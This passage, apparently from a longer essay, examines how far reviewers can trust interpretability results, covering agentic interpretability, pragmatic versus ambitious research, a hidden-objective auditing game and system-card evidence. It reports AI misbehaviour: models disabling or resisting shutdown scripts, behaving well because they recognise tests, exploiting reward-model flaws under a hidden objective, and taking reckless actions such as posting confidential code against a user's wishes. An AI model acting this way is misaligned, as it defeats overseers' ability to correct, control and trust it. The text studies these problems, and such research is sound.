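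It is unclear whether a language model knows or believes anything, but a reviewer may be able to learn from its explanations either way. Jennifer Lackey imagines a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils seem to learn that humans evolved. If Lackey is right, a report can pass on knowledge that its source lacks, provided the source is reliable. Some philosophers would say that a language model's output isn't testimony, since nobody vouches for it. On that view, the reviewer relies on it as people rely on a thermometer, and still needs to know whether it is accurate.

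The evidence on reliability varies with the kind of circuit. Someone who knows that a method found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals has good reason to trust it on the next one. The same method's labels for addition deserve much less trust, and Gemini's results give reason not to assume that a good record on one kind of network will carry over to another.

A reviewer can replace some of this trust with checking. Suppose an explanation contains hundreds of claims about labels and links. The reviewer picks 20 at random and repeats the experiments behind them. If all 20 pass, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 14 per cent of all the claims would fail. At a 14 per cent failure rate, the chance of all 20 passing would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5 per cent. The organisation claim could still be false, so the reviewer would need to test it separately.

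A reader may gain knowledge from a report without gaining understanding, because, as Hills argues, nobody acquires a skill just by being told something. Grimm's example of the late colleague who says "traffic" is a good reply to Hills in cases where the listener can already fill in the rest. The Dallas summary is probably one of these cases, because most readers know how a person would find the capital of a state. But given a summary of the networks that combine rearrangements, such as "all the neurons share one direction", most readers could only repeat it.

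Familiarity can also mislead readers. A reader who fills gaps in the Dallas summary with their idea of how people reason will not think of the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", which the summary left out, so they may understand the summary fully and still be wrong about the network.

### Models as teachers

A language model could also answer a reviewer's questions until the reviewer understands the circuit. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose research in this direction in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They define agentic interpretability as a conversation in which a language model works out what the user does and doesn't know, and uses this to help the user form a better idea of how the model works. They compare the model to a teacher who measures success by what the student understands.

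If understanding is a skill, teaching is a more promising way to pass it on than writing a report, because a teacher can set exercises and correct mistakes. A model teaching the Dallas circuit could ask the enthusiast what the studied model will output without its "say a capital" features. If the enthusiast answered "Austin", the teaching model could show them the actual result and ask what those features must have been doing.

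Kim and colleagues also imagine researchers talking to a model while they alter its internals, as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. This might expose a deceptive model, since its answers would have to fit what the researchers could see happening inside it. But they acknowledge that conversation may miss important behaviours, and think examining a network's internals directly may be better for high-stakes cases where a model might mislead people.

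Even an honest model may describe its own computation incorrectly. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the circuit they had traced worked differently. A model that teaches a circuit therefore needs to draw on experimental results and cannot rely on its own account.

The results are also harder to share, because each conversation is different. Kim and colleagues suggest ending with a written summary that others can read and criticise. Those readers would not have done the exercises, so they would again be relying on testimony.

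There is little evidence yet that this kind of teaching works. Kim and colleagues give hypothetical examples but no experiment. They cite a project that taught chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The project suggests that people can learn from a machine that plays better than they do, but the grandmasters learned about chess, whereas a reviewer has to learn how a network computes its answers. Hong and Roth's volunteers, who read a model's explanations but could not question it, became much more confident but at most slightly more accurate.

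Kim and colleagues expect evaluation to be difficult because the user's responses are part of the method. Researchers could add a group to the study of circuit explanations outlined earlier. People in this group would question a language model about the circuit, then predict the results of new interventions without the model's help. The researchers should also give some of the teaching models a false explanation, to find out whether people notice when a patient and responsive teacher is wrong.

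## What checking and understanding each justify relying on

How much a reviewer needs to understand depends on how people will use the result. A list of checked claims supports a narrow claim about a stated set of inputs well. It supports predictions of what a network will do on untested inputs less well, and it hardly supports a claim that the network lacks something, such as a mechanism for deceiving its users.

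### From narrow claims to claims of absence

Somani's proof about quotation marks covers only the 1,280 prompts in its declared domain. A reviewer who reruns his solver can rely on the result for those prompts without knowing what any part of the rebuilt circuit does. Anthropic's researchers wrote more generally on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023 that, for small enough circuits, statements about behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning, but that these statements cover much less than the behaviour of a whole model. Understanding the circuit would give the reviewer almost no further reason to believe Somani's result, though it might help them judge whether those 1,280 prompts were the right ones to choose.

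A prediction goes beyond the tested inputs. Suppose a circuit explanation gives the right answer on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts of one kind. A reviewer can then be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of prompts of that kind. But if 5 per cent of the prompts that users send are of another kind, the overall failure rate is

0.95 × (failure rate on the tested kind) + 0.05 × (failure rate on the other kind)

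The other kind could add anything up to 5 percentage points, and more tests of the original kind will not reduce this.

Someone who understands the explanation may be able to predict something about the other kind of prompt. For example, a person who knows that the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues works from an average can tell that long nested lists are risky and that a short list with unfamiliar contents probably isn't. Such inferences can be wrong, as one about Haiku's addition circuit was, so a prediction deserves more confidence if earlier predictions from the same explanation have succeeded.

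Showing that a network has no mechanism of a certain kind is harder than showing that it has one, because researchers have to rule it out everywhere instead of finding a single example. Behavioural tests can't rule a mechanism out, because it could stay inactive in every test, like the one in Hilton's imaginary model that behaves normally until 2032. Examining the internals can't rule it out either while parts of the network remain unexplained, and even an attribution graph for a single prompt contains error nodes, which stand for computation it doesn't explain. A reviewer who understood the whole network could work out where a mechanism for deception would have to act and look there, but nobody understands a large model that well.

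### The case for relying on checks alone

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of the process that matter for judging its results. He called it *essentially opaque* if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He was writing about computer simulations, which take too many steps between the starting equations and the result for anyone to follow. Large language models and the computer's part of the four-colour proof raise the same difficulty.

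Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argued that people can have good reason to believe the results of an opaque simulation. They built on reliabilism, the view that people are justified in holding a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Eyesight justifies someone's beliefs about the furniture in a room even if they know nothing about the retina. According to Durán and Formanek's version, *computational reliabilism*, researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results if it is reliable, and four sources of evidence can show that it is. Each has a counterpart for methods that produce circuit explanations:

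- **Verification and validation:** Researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world. Interpretability researchers can similarly compare the arrows in an attribution graph with the effects of interventions on the original network.
- **Robustness:** A result should survive reasonable changes to the assumptions. Many faithfulness scores fail this test, because they change with the way researchers remove parts.
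- **A record of successes and failures:** Researchers can count how often a method has been right, as Patel and colleagues did for questions about capitals.
- **Expert knowledge:** Experts judge whether the model and its results are sensible. In circuit analysis, they also choose the groups and the pruning thresholds.

If a method did well on all four, a reviewer would have good reason to accept its next result even if nobody could follow how the method produced it. Medicine has often worked this way. Doctors gave people aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and by then long experience had given them good reason to use it.

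Critics of reliabilism point out that any use of a method belongs to many classes of cases, and the method may be reliable in some and unreliable in others. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The method of Patel and colleagues did well on capitals and badly on addition. If someone asks a model to add the populations of two capitals, it is unclear whether to judge the method's reliability by its results on capitals or on addition.

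A defender can reply that the reviewer should use the narrowest class that has a decent record and refuse to rely on the method outside it. This is enough for narrow claims, but the reviewer would have to give up many predictions, because untested kinds of input have no record. The reviewer would also have to give up nearly all claims of absence, because building a record for those would require auditors to declare many large models free of deception and later find out whether they were right.

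### What a reviewer who understands can add

Understanding is most useful where there is no record, partly because it helps a reviewer notice untested cases. A reviewer who knows that the Dallas circuit has both a path through the state and a shortcut from the city might wonder about Portland, a name shared by cities in Oregon and Maine. If the prompt clearly means the one in Maine, the path through the state should lead to "Augusta", but a shortcut from "Portland" might still promote "Salem", the capital of Oregon. None of the swap experiments tested this.

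Understanding can also show where an explanation stops applying. For example, someone who knows how the networks Gross and colleagues studied work will be wary of sequences of very small numbers.

Understanding an explanation can also help a reviewer spot a coverage claim that is too strong. Suppose someone claimed that Haiku's answer depended entirely on the Texas features. A reviewer who understands the Dallas circuit would notice that this leaves out the shortcut.

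One objection is that programs can find gaps without understanding anything. Somani's solver found a counterexample to his proposed rule, and language-model agents can plan experiments. People can also overestimate how well they understand a model, as participants did in the study by Chromik and colleagues, and become complacent as a result.

The solver, however, searches only a declared domain for violations of a written rule, so it could not have found a fault that the rule did not cover. Complacency is a danger, but less so when the reviewer uses their understanding to think of new tests. If they are wrong about Portland, they waste one experiment. The danger is greater when they use their understanding to justify skipping a test, though sometimes they have no choice because the system they want to know about doesn't exist yet.

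### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Until late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind aimed for complete reverse-engineering, which means recovering the whole procedure a network has learned. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argued that researchers should judge their work by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. His team also wrote that near-complete understanding is not necessary for significant impact.

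Nanda's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model misbehaved 0 per cent of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represented awareness of being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This simple method, called steering, worked at least as well as more elaborate methods that use features.

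Nanda's team had learned a similar lesson after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into features much as replacement models do. The team expected classifiers built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The usual scores measure how well the features reproduce the original activations, and the team had not been able to tell from them whether the features would be useful.

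The team also prefers the simplest method that works, even if it ignores the network's internals. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it finished solving maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. But Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation did not carry over to all other models.

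Leo Gao, the lead author of the study of sparse networks, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he describes as his personal opinion. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals little, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger, which lets the programmer look inside the running program, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

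Gao also argues that if researchers don't know why a safety method works, they won't know when it will stop working. He compares using such a method to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs. Knowing why a method works helps researchers judge which changes might break it. Gao expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it.

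He admits that the field is far from this goal. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest measures of understanding that researchers can think of, so they use weaker ones. Even in his sparse networks, randomly chosen neurons are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team selected. He says full understanding might not be possible.

A commenter on Gao's article thinks the goal is unattainable because a network contains too much detail for one person to grasp, which is much the same reason Lillicrap and Kording give. Even answering one question perfectly would require an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates the answer. The commenter once hoped that looser, heuristic arguments would be enough, but now thinks that backup parts and parts that push against the right answer make these hard in practice too.

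*Balancing Rigor and Utility* endorses the pragmatic approach but warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to diverge from the real goal. Nanda's team recognises this danger. A lie detector that flags only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers cannot pursue understanding and task success together, because task success displaces understanding.

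The two camps are closer than their names suggest, because Nanda's team accepts predicting the effect of an intervention as a proxy task, and success at this is also one of the better tests of understanding. They disagree about how much of a network researchers need to explain. For narrow claims and for predictions about current models, Nanda seems right, because researchers can test whether partial understanding is enough. Gao's case is stronger for future models, since nobody can test those yet.

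Neither checking nor understanding can currently support a strong claim that a model lacks some property. In an interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic way to understand models well enough to give robust guarantees. He told 80,000 Hours that he wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Gao's approach might eventually provide more, but his team's circuits cover only simple tasks in small models. Barez and colleagues list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems.

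### The auditing game

Researchers can learn how much to trust a search by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on invented documents that described flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that its training had not rewarded, so it seemed to have learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models liked.

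Four teams who knew nothing about the objective had up to three days to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, without access to its weights or training data, and did not find the objective.

In a follow-up study, researchers who knew the objective compared eight techniques. One technique, which did not require access to the model's internals, was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation. This could reveal information about the objective, which the model usually did not disclose when it answered as the assistant.

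The game supports the pragmatic view because the teams could succeed without explaining how the network carried out its objective. Knowing the objective was enough to make new predictions, for example that the model would add chocolate to a recipe that didn't need it.

The game was probably easier than a real audit. Nanda's team has pointed out that the data included a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for them. If a model acquired a hidden objective by accident, its training data might not include documents describing it. The teams also knew they were in an exercise, which gave them a reason to keep looking.

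The results also show how little a failed search can prove. Let *p* be the probability, before a search, that a model has a hidden objective, and *d* the probability that the search would find it if it existed. If the search never gives false alarms, then after it finds nothing the probability of a hidden objective is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

If *p* is 10 per cent and *d* is 75 per cent, as three successes out of four suggest, the probability falls to 2.7 per cent. But with only four teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval for *d* runs from about 19 to 99 per cent, so the probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 8 per cent. The calculation also assumes that a real hidden objective would be as easy to find as the planted one.

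### Interpretability in system cards

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests and risks. Several of Anthropic's 2026 cards use interpretability findings as evidence about why a model misbehaved.

According to hugobowne's *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model once posted confidential code publicly against the user's wishes. Another time, a user asked it to stop one evaluation and it stopped everyone's. During such episodes, features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unwanted means, not to pursue hidden goals. In June, Anthropic wrote that the model's successor, Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless actions, and that interpretability analyses indicated "it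 is aware that these actions are transgressive".

An active "concealment" feature is weaker evidence than this wording suggests. The label has to be right, and the feature might also respond to text that is merely about concealment. Even if the label is right, researchers cannot show that the feature influenced the action without suppressing it and seeing whether the model acts differently. The statement about hidden goals is a claim that there are none, and the same features could be active either way. An outside reader can understand Anthropic's claims but cannot check them without the model's weights and features.

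Outsiders can judge intervention results more easily. When Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in earlier models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that model's card on a similar experiment, whose result also had two possible explanations. The model may behave well partly because it recognises tests, or the direction that researchers subtract may contain other concepts related to misbehaviour, so that removing it causes the bad behaviour. A reader who understands this difference could suggest subtracting other directions of the same size as a comparison. They could try this on an open model, but the result would not settle the question for Claude.

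The most ambitious claim of absence is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". The argument has four supporting claims:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training processes for these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
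- It is unlikely given the alignment assessment, which in Anthropic's system cards includes interpretability analyses.

None of these claims is as strong as the conclusion, so the conclusion depends on how they combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each line of evidence has a 20 per cent chance of missing a misaligned model. If the four fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. If one blind spot affects them all, it could be as high as 20 per cent. One possible blind spot, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. This could make the alignment assessments of this model and earlier ones too favourable. A reviewer could therefore confirm all four supporting claims and still doubt the conclusion.

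Anthropic limits the claim to *pervasive* misalignment. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues only that the expected harm is low. This distinction is sensible because a search is more likely to miss something that appears rarely.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, it wrote that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties and that an earlier model, Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk. By September it had raised its overall assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It kept the "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed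 away from that claim. Anthropic attributed the change in its assessment to its models' behavior, not to a new discovery about their internals.

Outside readers have criticised the cards' reasoning without being able to rerun the experiments. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. He also reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the risk report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Other companies' cards may contain less information. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

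*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card states some verdicts more confidently than its methods justify. One reason is that most of the evaluators come from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic's risk report has the same problem because it includes a review by Claude. An independent team would be better placed to find a shared mistake, but the public version of the risk report is redacted, and the only team that failed in the auditing game was the one that could only send prompts.
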